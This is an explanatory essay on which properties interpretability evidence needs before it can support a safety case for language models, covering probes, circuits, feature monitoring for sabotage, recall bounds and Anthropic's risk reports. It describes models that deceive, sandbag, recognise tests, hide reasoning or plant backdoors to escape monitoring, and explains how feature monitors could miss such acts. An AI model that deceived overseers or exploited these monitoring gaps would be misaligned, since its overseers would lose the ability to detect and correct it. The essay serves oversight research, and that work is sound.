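# Which Properties a Model's Internal Representations Need Before They Can Support a Safety Case

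## Safety cases and the properties asked of internal evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Since about 2024, a growing number of researchers and developers have been adapting the format to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

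Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a language model turns input text into output text. Its researchers produce readings of the model's internals, for example that a certain pattern of numbers stands for a concept, or that a handful of components produce a certain behaviour. A developer could use such a reading in a safety case, for instance to support the claim that a model has no hidden goal. How much weight the reading deserves depends on properties such as whether it matches what the model computes or only sounds right, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, and whether another analyst with the same tools would find it again. Each subfield has its own tests for these properties and tends to report only those. The auditor, meaning whoever inside or outside the developer must decide whether the safety case holds, has to make sense of these different tests.

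### Claim, argument, evidence and defeater

Most safety cases for AI systems share one format. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 112 studies, defines the format's three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that connects the two.

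Suppose a university wants to give its chemistry students an AI assistant. The claim is that the assistant will not give a student instructions for making a nerve agent. The evidence is a log showing that the assistant refused all 3,000 test requests for such instructions. The argument is that the testers wrote the requests to resemble what a determined student would try, so refusal in the tests predicts refusal in use.

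A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would invalidate a step of the safety case. For example, the assistant might refuse requests in English, the only language tested, but comply with them in Welsh. Or it might refuse only when it detects signs that it is being tested. Testers can settle the first doubt in an afternoon, but more tests of the same kind can't settle the second, because the assistant might detect those too.

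Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021, is in large part a search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case. Its users write a negative account of the case alongside the positive one and aim for confidence that no remaining doubt would overturn the conclusion. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) also want decision-makers to show that they can explain and challenge the case. Developers work fast and increasingly let AI draft the paperwork, so a coherent document no longer proves that anybody understands the system. Decision-makers would also list the case's "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are true enough for the purpose. Every reading of a model's internals is a simplification.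 For example, "this pattern stands for danger" leaves out most of what the pattern does, so the auditor has to judge whether the statement is true enough for the decision at hand.

All this is harder for AI than for aviation. An aircraft maker specifies a part before building it, whereas AI developers train a model and then find out what it can do. The firm that deploys a model may also have no control over when its supplier changes it, as Lee and colleagues point out, so the system in use can come to differ from the one described in the safety case.

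### Who asks for safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* made the clearest demand of the year, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does). Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal the company called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI conceded that safety cases for AI will struggle to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Two months later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards that such documentation could cover: sandboxes that contain models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use them, and protections against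 misuse and misalignment after release.

Legal pressure is less direct. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) replaced a vetoed bill that would have required third-party safety determinations. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) criticize the new law for keeping the older bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropping the means of checking them, leaving only disclosure and incident reports. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to show how its practices align with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI also supports two other California bills, SB 813 on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. A duty to undergo an audit would not itself require a developer to write a safety case, but the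 auditor would need some material to examine.

### Why outputs may not be enough

Behavioural tests are the most common kind of evidence in existing safety cases. Lee and colleagues' map of the literature lists about forty studies that use them and six that explicitly use mechanistic evidence, meaning evidence from inside the model.

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for many purposes. Testers can use them to bound a model's bias or robustness, and can show that a model has a capability by getting it to use that capability once. Claims of absence are harder to support. A model that conceals a hidden objective whenever it is being evaluated produces the same test record as a model that has none, so an auditor cannot use the record to tell them apart. This follows from logic alone, but how much it matters in practice depends on whether real models can recognise a test and adjust to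 it.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Human or automated monitors can read this reasoning, which gives an auditor more evidence than the answer alone, but it can leave out what mattered. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues that gave hints to reasoning models, which often did not reveal that they had used them. Seth and Sankarapu describe a result on large reasoning models in which the tendency to refuse a request, measured inside the model, drops sharply partway through the reasoning, before the answer begins, so the drop is not visible to someone watching only the output.

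Some researchers, including Konrad and colleagues, doubt that auditors should examine a model's internals, or at least that they should insist on it. Konrad and colleagues argue that mechanistic transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for approving a use. They compare a model to a surgeon. Medical boards rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring and the power to withdraw a licence, without requiring a theory of the surgeon's cognition. They want AI deployment to rest on similar institutions.

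Konrad and colleagues make a good case for "not sufficient". They cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues with a gap of 53 percentage points between the hazards that researchers could detect in a model's internals and the model's output behaviour. An auditor who had read the hazard in the internals and concluded that the model would warn the patient would have been wrong about half the time. Konrad and colleagues say that "not necessary" holds on the condition that somebody can check the outputs independently. A chemist can check whether a set of instructions would produce a nerve agent, but nobody can check the output of a model whose fault is that it behaves well while watched, which is the case for which people propose internal evidence.

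Seth and Sankarapu think interpretability is necessary for claims about hidden objectives but still too immature to support them alone. Both camps therefore leave open what properties an internal reading would need to count as evidence.

### What researchers read inside a model

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. A representation is a pattern in the activations that a researcher takes to stand for something, such as a belief, a plan or a concept. When researchers take a single direction or unit in the activations to stand for one concept, they call it a feature.

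A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces one behaviour. One well-studied circuit completes repeated sequences, so that a small model given A B C A B predicts C. It uses two kinds of component. One copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also carries information about B. The other, acting at the last B, uses that information to locate C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from November, uses this example to show what a verified mechanism looks like, and adds that the picture gets more complicated in larger models.

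A probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a labelled property, such as whether the model is lying. Its recall is the share of true cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Seth and Sankarapu quote results for probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If 100 out of 100,000 responses were deceptive, such a probe would flag 95 to 99 of them, along with about 1,000 honest ones. It may be an excellent first filter before human review, but a flag is poor proof that a particular response is deceptive, because about ten in eleven flags would be false.

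Probes only read activations, so researchers intervene to find out whether a component affects the model's behavior. In ablation, they remove the component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to an average, and see what changes. In patching, they replace its activation with the value from another input. For example, an analyst could record a component's activation on a request about nerve agents and insert it while the chemistry assistant processes a request about soap. If the assistant then refuses to discuss soap, the component is involved in refusal.

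### Five properties

**Faithfulness** means that an explanation matches the computation the model performs. The term comes from explainable language processing, where researchers argued around 2019 over whether maps of attention weights, the numbers that govern how much the model draws on each earlier word, explain the model's output or only look like explanations. An explanation can persuade without being faithful. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who asks a diagnostic system for its reasons. If the explanation leads the doctor to trust a wrong answer, it has failed, even if the doctor is satisfied with it.

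Researchers use "faithfulness" for more than one property. The survey by Barez and colleagues uses "attribution faithfulness" for how well the importance a method assigns to a component agrees with the effect of intervening on that component. It also reports that many circuit researchers call a circuit faithful when it is both necessary for the behaviour (removing it degrades the behaviour) and sufficient for it (the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour). An auditor who reads a faithfulness score of 0.9 therefore needs to find out which property was measured.

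**Completeness** means that the explanation leaves out nothing that contributes to the behaviour in question. In circuit analysis, the natural test is to disable everything outside the proposed circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains, though the scores built on this test have their own problems. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. They suggest that components outside the circuit may handle edge cases. Explaining 80 per cent is therefore a good result for a scientist who wants the main mechanism, but could be a bad one for an auditor, who expects trouble on unusual inputs.

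**Uniqueness**, which specialists call identifiability, means that only one explanation passes the tests, apart from stated and harmless differences such as the order in which an analyst numbers the features. It is studied mainly in causal representation learning, which asks under what assumptions observed data determine the hidden variables that generated them. Interpretability researchers have mostly not addressed this question. Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification." An explanation can score well on every test even when several other explanations would also score well.

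Their best example comes from work by Makelov and colleagues. Patching what looked like the right direction for a known feature changed the model's behaviour as expected. Activating a direction at right angles to it, within the same small subspace, had the same effect, so the effect, though real, did not single out the feature.

Lin and Liu also audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section dedicated to its identification assumptions. Five of the ten treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so in part. This is limited evidence because one person coded a hand-picked sample. Two coders then extended the audit to 30 papers, but they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the body of a paper. The argument about uniqueness does not depend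 on these counts.

**Stability** means that another training run, or another competent analyst, would reach the same finding. This became a pressing concern with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary whose size the analyst chooses. Lin and Liu report that Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. So two analysts who differ only in the size they choose would give the auditor different lists of the model's concepts.

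**Causal relevance** means that changing the representation changes the model's behaviour in the predicted way. The strictest version comes from work on causal abstraction, in which researchers write down a small algorithm with named variables, such as "does the request name a weapon?" and "refuse if so". They swap activations between inputs and check that the model's output changes exactly as the algorithm's output would if the corresponding variable were changed. A probe alone provides no such evidence, because activations can contain information that nothing downstream uses.

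A small example is enough to distinguish the five properties. Suppose the chemistry assistant has two internal units, A and B, that both switch on when a request names a nerve agent, and the assistant refuses if either is on. A third unit, C, switches on for the same requests because the testers happened to write them all as long messages, but no later part of the model uses C.

One analyst reports that A triggers refusal. The report is faithful, since A does feed into refusal, and it has causal relevance, since patching A's "on" value into a request about soap makes the assistant refuse. It is incomplete because it omits B, and it fails uniqueness because the report "B triggers refusal" passes the same tests. Ablating A changes nothing, since B alone still triggers refusal, so an auditor who saw only the ablation would wrongly conclude that A plays no role in refusal.

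A colleague reports that unit A or unit B triggers refusal. That report is faithful and complete for this assistant. If the developer retrains the assistant from another random starting point, it may end up with one such unit or five, in which case the finding is not stable.

Somebody else fits a probe to C. With the usual penalty on large weights there is exactly one best-fitting probe, so the result is unique, and everybody who repeats the fit will get it. It predicts refusal perfectly on the test set. Removing C from the model has no effect whatever, and a short request for a nerve agent would go undetected. (The probe also lacks construct validity: it measures message length under the name of danger.)

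### The published lists compared

Researchers have begun to publish criteria for this kind of evidence. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists five dimensions for judging any interpretability method. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, lists eight requirements for a whole auditing process, from domain experts defining the safety property to checks on any correction to the model. Lee and colleagues name five criteria for any type of evidence in a safety case. The table arranges the items in these lists by the question each one addresses.

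| Question about the evidence | Barez and colleagues: evaluation dimensions | *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*: requirements in its abstract | Lee and colleagues: evidence criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reading match the computation? | Attribution faithfulness | Validated circuits; faithful translation into domain concepts | – |
| How much does it account for? | Completeness | Coverage estimates with each explanation | Coverage |
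| Would a repeat give the same result? | Stability | – | Reproducibility |
| Does intervening change behaviour as predicted? | Causal validity | Corrections checked for persistence and side effects | – |
| Can the people concerned use it? | Human interpretability | Safety properties defined by domain experts; explanations in their terms | – |
| Is it the only reading that passes? | – | – | – |
| Did somebody without a stake produce or check it? | – | – | Independence |
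| Does it concern the system as it is now? | – | – | Recency |
| Do the tested inputs resemble real use? | – | – | Representativeness |

The safety-case list includes independence, recency and representativeness, but the interpretability list does not. All three concern how the evidence relates to the world outside the experiment, and internal readings are vulnerable on each. A probe trained on last month's version of a model may give wrong readings on this month's, because further training changes the activations. The closest equivalent in the survey is a stability test proposed by Barez and colleagues, which compares checkpoints, or saved versions of a model. This test can show that a finding is robust, but it does not require anyone to repeat the analysis on the released version.

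Independence is probably the hardest property to get. An outsider checking a probe needs a held-out set of labelled examples and access to the model's weights or activations. Seth and Sankarapu compared the assumptions in 21 governance instruments with what independent evaluators can access. They examined seven of the instruments closely, and access did not match every claim in any of them. They call an assurance "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions. Their ratings rest partly on judgement and on voluntary access agreements from 2024 and 2025, so the details will become outdated, but the developer still holds the model and decides who may inspect it.

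The same word can have different meanings in different lists. In the survey, behavioural coverage is the share of a set of prompts, chosen by the researcher, on which the identified components have at least some minimum effect. When Lee and colleagues discuss behavioural testing, they mean coverage of the contexts in which people will operate the system. A refusal circuit could have the minimum effect on all 3,000 English test requests, and so score 100% on the survey's measure, even if nobody had tested requests in Welsh. The useful sense for an auditor is closer to the one in the safety-case literature: coverage is the share of the cases the auditor cares about, including rare ones, that the method would reveal.

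The safety-case list also has gaps. For six of their seven families of evidence, Lee and colleagues say what reviewers should look for, such as sound proofs in formal verification or authentic records in field data. They describe the seventh, mechanistic evidence, but give no test of its quality. If students who ask for nerve agents do tend to write long messages, a developer could satisfy all five general criteria with the probe on C by having an outside firm refit it every month on a representative sample of requests. Checking the probe against the list would not reveal that the model ignores C.

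None of the lists includes uniqueness. Barez and colleagues discuss identifiability as a difficulty with sparse autoencoders, but don't make it one of their five dimensions. They also concede that thresholds for passing their tests may lack a theoretical basis, and that testing a method on all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* says that current methods fail two of its eight requirements: locating circuits automatically at scale, and translating findings faithfully into domain concepts with a figure for coverage.

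The lists mostly give no rule for combining their items. Konrad and colleagues do give one for their own list, which covers institutions such as monitoring and appeal. The lowest score among the required items determines the overall result, and a zero on any of them means approval is withheld. A similar rule seems right for internal evidence, except that the required items depend on the claim. A perfect score for stability does not make the probe on C better evidence.

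### What an auditor may need to establish

The claim "this output is deceptive" concerns a single case. Strategic deception means acting to cause a false belief in someone to reach a goal, so a detector has to respond to that and not to fiction or honest error. Beyond this, the auditor mainly needs the detector's recall and false-alarm rate, measured on cases like the one in hand, and some idea of how common deception is. Uniqueness hardly matters, because any direction in the activations that works as a detector will do. The signal doesn't even have to be causally relevant, so long as it keeps accompanying the deception.

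Lee and colleagues class claims that hold only within stated limits as constrained claims. One example is the claim that a model never deceives in a given setting. The limits make this claim manageable, but it still covers every case inside them. After 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand at 95 per cent confidence, and that figure assumes that the tests are drawn from the same population as real use. A detector helps if its failure to fire is evidence that the model is not deceiving, which depends on the detector's coverage of different kinds of deception. A probe with 95 per cent recall would almost never miss several deceptions in a row if its misses were independent, but misses tend to cluster. The probe might miss a kind of deception that was absent from its training data every time, and a recall figure measured on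 other kinds would not reflect this.

*The model cannot do X.* Although one success proves that a model has a capability, no number of failures proves that it lacks one, because the testers may have prompted it badly or the model may have held back. Konrad and colleagues cite work by van der Weij and colleagues in which language models were prompted or trained to underperform selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities. Lee and colleagues separate claims that rest on outside controls, such as cutting off network access, from claims about the model itself. The strongest claim of the second kind is that the model could not cause serious harm however anyone modified or used it. To support that claim with internal evidence, a researcher would have to show that nothing in the network could contribute to X. That would require a far more complete account of the network than a circuit that explains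 60 to 80 per cent of one behaviour.

*The test results carry over to deployment.* Most behavioural safety cases rely on this claim without discussing it. Its chief defeater is evaluation awareness, which means that a model internally represents that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. On a benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which Konrad and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Researchers with access to the model's internals, and not just its outputs, can find the representation of "this is a test", suppress it, run the tests again and see whether the model behaves worse. Unchanged behaviour is reassuring only if the model uses the representation that was suppressed and has no second one, like unit B, that serves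 the same function.

*The filed account of the model is correct.* Here the auditor must approve the explanation itself. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but Seth and Sankarapu observe that it sets no fidelity threshold or verification method. Under a permissive reading, a developer could comply by supplying a picture of attention weights. Under a strict reading, the explanation has to be faithful, and uniqueness, which the user of a lie detector can ignore, becomes hard to do without. Suppose the university's consultant files "A triggers refusal" and the regulator's analyst reports "B triggers refusal". Both reports have the same scores, but a developer who relied on either one to repair a faulty refusal would repair only half of it.

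## Anthropic's sketch of a safety case based on monitoring features

The first safety case sketch in Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, relies mainly on evidence from inside the model. ASL-4 is the fourth AI Safety Level in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties precautions to the harm a model could do. A model at that level might help somebody build a biological weapon, copy itself onto other computers or carry out AI research unaided. Its developer can therefore no longer argue that it is too weak to be dangerous, and has to show instead that it won't commit sabotage, for example by tampering with safety research or with its own tests.

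Grosse presented the sketches as hypothetical examples and wrote that none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". The first supports a claim that something is absent, which is the kind of claim that behavioural tests support least well. The developer identifies the features that would be active if the model intended harm, monitors them while the model is in use, and treats their inactivity as evidence that the model is not attempting sabotage.

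### How the argument runs

A coding agent that maintains the servers where its developer runs its models could plant a backdoor, a hidden way in that a later model might use to escape monitoring.

The developer first trains a sparse autoencoder, or something similar, on the agent's activations. Researchers then search the resulting dictionary for what Grosse calls "features of high concern", such as one representing the intent to carry out a harmful plan. They can have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it. They can also tell the agent to act maliciously, or perturb its activations until it does, and see which features activate. Other features, such as one for deception, are only of medium concern, because an agent also has to represent lying when it writes a detective story.

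The developer then monitors these features in both internal and external deployment, and analyzes a session in detail when it triggers an alarm. If the high-concern features fire more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

The central claim is that the agent could not plant its backdoor, or undermine the people overseeing it, without setting off an alarm. The evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw in order to test detection methods. If a model organism stops planting backdoors once researchers ablate the feature for harmful intent, the feature seems to be necessary for planting them. To check the whole method, a red team trains a model to misbehave in a specific context, and a blue team tries to expose it with the same tools.

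In Grosse's plan, researchers can also steer features, turning them up or down by hand, to check behavioural tests for evaluation awareness. This use requires less of the internal evidence, which only has to make those tests more trustworthy. It is the part of the sketch that Anthropic later put into practice.

### What the steps assume

Monitoring features can catch harmful intent only if that intent has a feature. The agent might plant the backdoor through a combination of features that each look harmless, or through a mechanism that sparse autoencoders don't pick up. Ablating features in model organisms can't rule this out, because the agent may have a mechanism that the model organisms lack. The chemistry assistant in the earlier example refused if either unit A or unit B was on. Researchers who studied a sister model with only A would have found that A was necessary for refusal, which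 isn't true of the assistant.

One reader of the sketch would be more than 80 per cent confident that a feature would catch any particular sabotage attempt in deployment if it met two conditions, but doubted that researchers would find such a feature. It would have to prove necessary for every act of sabotage across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and researchers would have to have found it without much searching through those acts. Catching four attempts in five would cut the risk about fivefold, provided that the company shut the model down after catching one.

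Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anybody would find one. Under the withdrawal rule, a usable feature has to stay silent almost all the time in normal use. But a sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data. If the intent to plant a backdoor never occurs there, the dictionary will have no feature for it. (Even a feature that does occur there may be missing from a smaller dictionary.)

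The data therefore have to come from somewhere other than ordinary use, and Goldowsky-Dill considered several options. Researchers could build the dictionary on the model from before safety training. They could feed the model transcripts of harmful acts that it did not write, or perturb its activations. They could also instruct it to do harm, although a developer would hope that a model this capable refuses to take catastrophic actions even when told to. It is easier to get data for features of medium concern. A model readily lies when it plays a dishonest car salesman or the party game Mafia, and a deception feature learned from those examples might also fire when the model assures an engineer that its backdoored code is safe.

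All of these routes depend on transfer, meaning that a feature found in one setting has to fire for the same reason when the model acts on its own initiative in deployment. Goldowsky-Dill thought that researchers could gather enough evidence to make transfer likely, but would struggle to become highly confident in it. They would need several realistic model organisms to check it. Organisms trained on poisoned data seem feasible. Realistic schemers, models that pursue a hidden goal while pretending not to, are much harder to build, and a developer who waits to catch and study a real one is taking a large risk.

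Grosse replied that finding the features is an open problem and may not be achievable. He suggested that if no single feature is reliable enough, a rule combining several might be. For instance, the alarm could sound when the feature for harmful intent is active and the features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not. This rule would prevent a false alarm on the detective story, but it would miss an agent that planned its backdoor in the form of a story. Grosse took no position on where the model organisms would come from.

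Finally, the model must not suppress the feature while it acts on the intent, which is one reason the sketch rules out training against the features developers monitor.

### What silence proves

Suppose all these assumptions hold to some degree. How much can an auditor conclude from a monitor that never fires?

Let *q* be the share of transcripts in which the model attempts sabotage, *r* the monitor's recall for such attempts, and *n* the number of transcripts it has covered. Assume that the transcripts are independent and representative of the use that the claim is about. Each one then has a probability of *qr* of containing an attempt that the monitor flags. The probability of seeing no alarm in *n* transcripts is at most (1 − *qr*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*nqr*). For 95 per cent confidence, the auditor asks how large *q* could be before complete silence would have had less than a 5 per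 cent chance. As e⁻³ is about 0.05, that happens at *nqr* = 3, so the upper bound is

*q* ≤ 3 / (*n* · *r*), approximately.

The earlier figure for 3,000 tests without a failure, a true rate of up to one in a thousand, is the special case where *r* = 1. After a million silent transcripts, the bounds are:

| Recall for the real threat | Upper bound on sabotage attempts per million transcripts |
|---|---|
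| 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 300 |
| Unknown | No bound |

With a recall of 0.01, a monitor would raise three alarms on average if a million transcripts contained 300 attempts, and about one time in twenty it would raise none. If the developer knows that recall is this low, it can compensate by collecting a hundred times as many transcripts as a perfect monitor would need. No amount of data compensates for unknown recall, because a monitor that can't detect this kind of sabotage will raise no alarms whether the model attempts it every day or never. The auditor therefore needs a lower limit for recall on the real threat before a long period without alarms can count as evidence that the model isn't attempting sabotage.

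The lower limit on recall would have to come from the model organisms. Suppose the red team builds ten and the blue team's method catches them all. A method with a recall of 0.74 would do this about one time in twenty, so 0.74 is the lower limit at 95 per cent confidence, and the bound for a million transcripts rises only from 3 to about 4. This calculation assumes that the real threat comes from the same population as the ten organisms, but a red team builds only the flaws that it can think of and knows how to train. Somebody also has to label correctly which of the organisms' transcripts contain sabotage or deception, which is difficult.

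The withdrawal rule lowers recall further. At the 1 per cent false-alarm rate quoted earlier for probes, a million harmless transcripts would set off about 10,000 alarms. To keep the number to five, the developer needs a rate of five in a million. The obvious method is to raise the threshold at which a feature counts as active, but then the monitor will miss fainter cases. Even five alarms weaken the safety case if nobody can establish that they were false, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 10.5.

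Independence is also doubtful for the most worrying kind of model, one with a persistent hidden goal. Such a model would have no reason to attempt sabotage at random. It might wait for one good opportunity, which may not have appeared in the first million transcripts. In that case, we can infer little from the absence of earlier alerts. The safety case then depends on the monitor catching the attempt when it comes, which again has probability *r*.

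### Understanding most of a model

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that researchers will not be able to avoid the problem of recall by understanding a model so well that no plan for sabotage could stay hidden, at least not to the standard people want. He had previously believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

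The difficulty Nanda raises is proving a negative. Researchers can find evidence for a deception circuit, but to show that there is none they would need to know that they had not missed it. Nobody knows whether that requires understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model, and the percentage may be the wrong thing to measure. A behaviour that occurs once in a million transcripts could depend on a part of the network that contributes almost nothing to the other transcripts, so an explanation could score 99.9 per cent on ordinary text and still miss every instance of sabotage.

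One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part. The auditor would then no longer need to know what the remaining 0.1 per cent did, because it would not be running.

Others in the discussion answered that current explanations are nowhere near good enough. One estimated that they account for 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of a model that they try to explain. The higher figure that Barez and colleagues give for a typical circuit also concerns one behaviour at a time. A subtler problem is that when researchers replace a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, they also pass on the exact strength of every feature, and some features may not mean quite what their labels suggest. The reconstruction could therefore still carry information that the researchers don't know about, even though they kept it because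 they understood it.

Nanda complained more broadly that people apply a double standard. They reject behavioural tests because a clever model could fool them, but trust internal readings whose errors may be just as fundamental. By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubted that either approach would reach that level for an AI far more intelligent than its overseers. He was not very sure of this forecast, partly because AI systems may come to do much of the interpretability research themselves.

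He still wanted to include interpretability as one of several signals. How much a second signal adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose a monitor that reads the coding agent's written reasoning and a feature monitor each catch half of all sabotage attempts. If they miss the same attempts, the second monitor adds nothing. If their misses are independent, together they catch 75 per cent, and the bound after a million transcripts without an alert falls from 6 to 4.

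There is some reason to expect internal and behavioural methods to miss different cases. Companies put a lot of training into making a model's output look friendly and much less into how its activations look. One reply to Nanda concluded from this that experiments on model organisms may make behavioural methods look better than they are. Researchers rarely train an organism's output as thoroughly as a company trains its product's, so asking the organism about its hidden goal may work far better than asking the product would. This seems a good argument for collecting internal evidence, although it provides no estimate of recall.

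### What Anthropic's own reports relied on

Anthropic's first attempt at a full safety argument for a deployed model concerned Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) recalled that the original plan was to make three largely independent arguments: that the model is not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it does not intend any, and that the company would notice and intervene in time if it tried. Such a plan is attractive because, if each argument had a one in ten chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, all three would fail together only one time in a thousand.

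Bowman found that none of the three arguments was strong enough to stand alone. The argument from incapacity was dubious for simple kinds of sabotage because current models, without monitoring, can already "do a lot of quite scary things". It therefore depended on the monitoring in the third argument, so the two arguments' chances of failure cannot simply be multiplied as if they were independent. The argument about intentions nearly worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign plans, but could not rule out rare cases in which something in the context makes a model depart from its normal persona. The third argument, about noticing and intervening, fell short because no leading developer had all the necessary infrastructure, and there were awkward trade-offs over privacy and response time.

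Interpretability would have been part of the argument about intentions. Feature monitoring can't easily fill the gap that Bowman describes there, because nobody has measured the monitor's recall in contexts that nobody thought to test.

The team instead listed nine pathways to catastrophe, such as the model stealing its own weights or tampering with safety experiments, and wrote a few pages on why each was unlikely. A few dozen small claims about capabilities, behaviour and monitoring supported these arguments. The work took about six months, much of it spent asking people across the company who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anybody would respond. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team chose the term "risk report" over "safety case" because they were describing the existing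 level of risk, not arguing that it met a level fixed in advance.

Anthropic (2025) judged the risk from Opus 4 to be "very low, but not completely negligible", using almost no internal evidence. It said it had not used interpretability tools "in any significant way" in its alignment audit. It relied instead on the model's unreliability at long tasks, its poor performance when asked to hide what it was doing, a wide range of behavioural tests and its similarity to earlier models. On the possibility that Opus 4 was pretending to be less capable than it was, Anthropic said it would have hoped to rely more on internal evidence if it had not already deployed broadly similar models. This suggests that such evidence will start to matter when a new model differs too much from its predecessors for their record to be a useful guide.

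METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to unredacted material and agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about reasoning that leaves no written trace. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) argues that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without this becoming obvious in the tests. A model needs many written steps to plan an elaborate theft of its own weights, but it might recognize that it is being tested and should behave well without writing anything. The reviewers thought this unlikely in Opus 4, and it lowered their confidence only slightly.

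Anthropic also disclosed that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, and said it had moved away from this practice in newer models. The problem has not gone away, however. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, lists among its topics the fact that models' reasoning was exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot". A second signal from inside the model would be more valuable the less an auditor can trust its written reasoning.

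In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 gave internal evidence a larger role. The report cites four sources of evidence for its claim that the company found no signs of dangerous, coherent goals: interpretability investigations, simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and external testing. Anthropic said it had "experimented with" interpretability tools including sparse autoencoder features and language models trained to answer questions about activations. But it did not make its case depend on these tools. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand its models' internal states well enough for a definitive assessment, and compared this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in a human.

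Steering was the most practical contribution. Researchers ran most of the important behavioural tests twice, once normally and once while inhibiting features that could lead the model to believe it was being tested. This required features that represent being tested, which are much easier to find than a feature that fires only during sabotage, because models are tested all the time.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, replaces Bowman's three arguments with two, one about how likely the model is to attempt harm and one about how likely an attempt is to succeed. Steering modestly increased some bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic took this as "some evidence" against misalignment that appears only when the model believes a situation is real, but acknowledged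 that it had no direct evidence that steering would reveal such misalignment and had not applied steering in its most realistic tests. To address evaluation awareness, it relied mainly on data from real use inside the company, where there is no test for the model to recognise.

The monitoring described in April also differs from the 2024 sketch. It relies mainly on copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which read what Mythos Preview writes, including its reasoning, after the fact. One of these monitors reads only a 5 per cent sample of some traffic, so its recall there cannot exceed 0.05, however good it is at detecting attempts. If it flagged nothing in a million transcripts, they could still contain 60 or more attempts. Anthropic has other safeguards, including further monitors and code review. An auditor can calculate the limit on this monitor's recall, but still cannot calculate a comparable limit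 for features of high concern.

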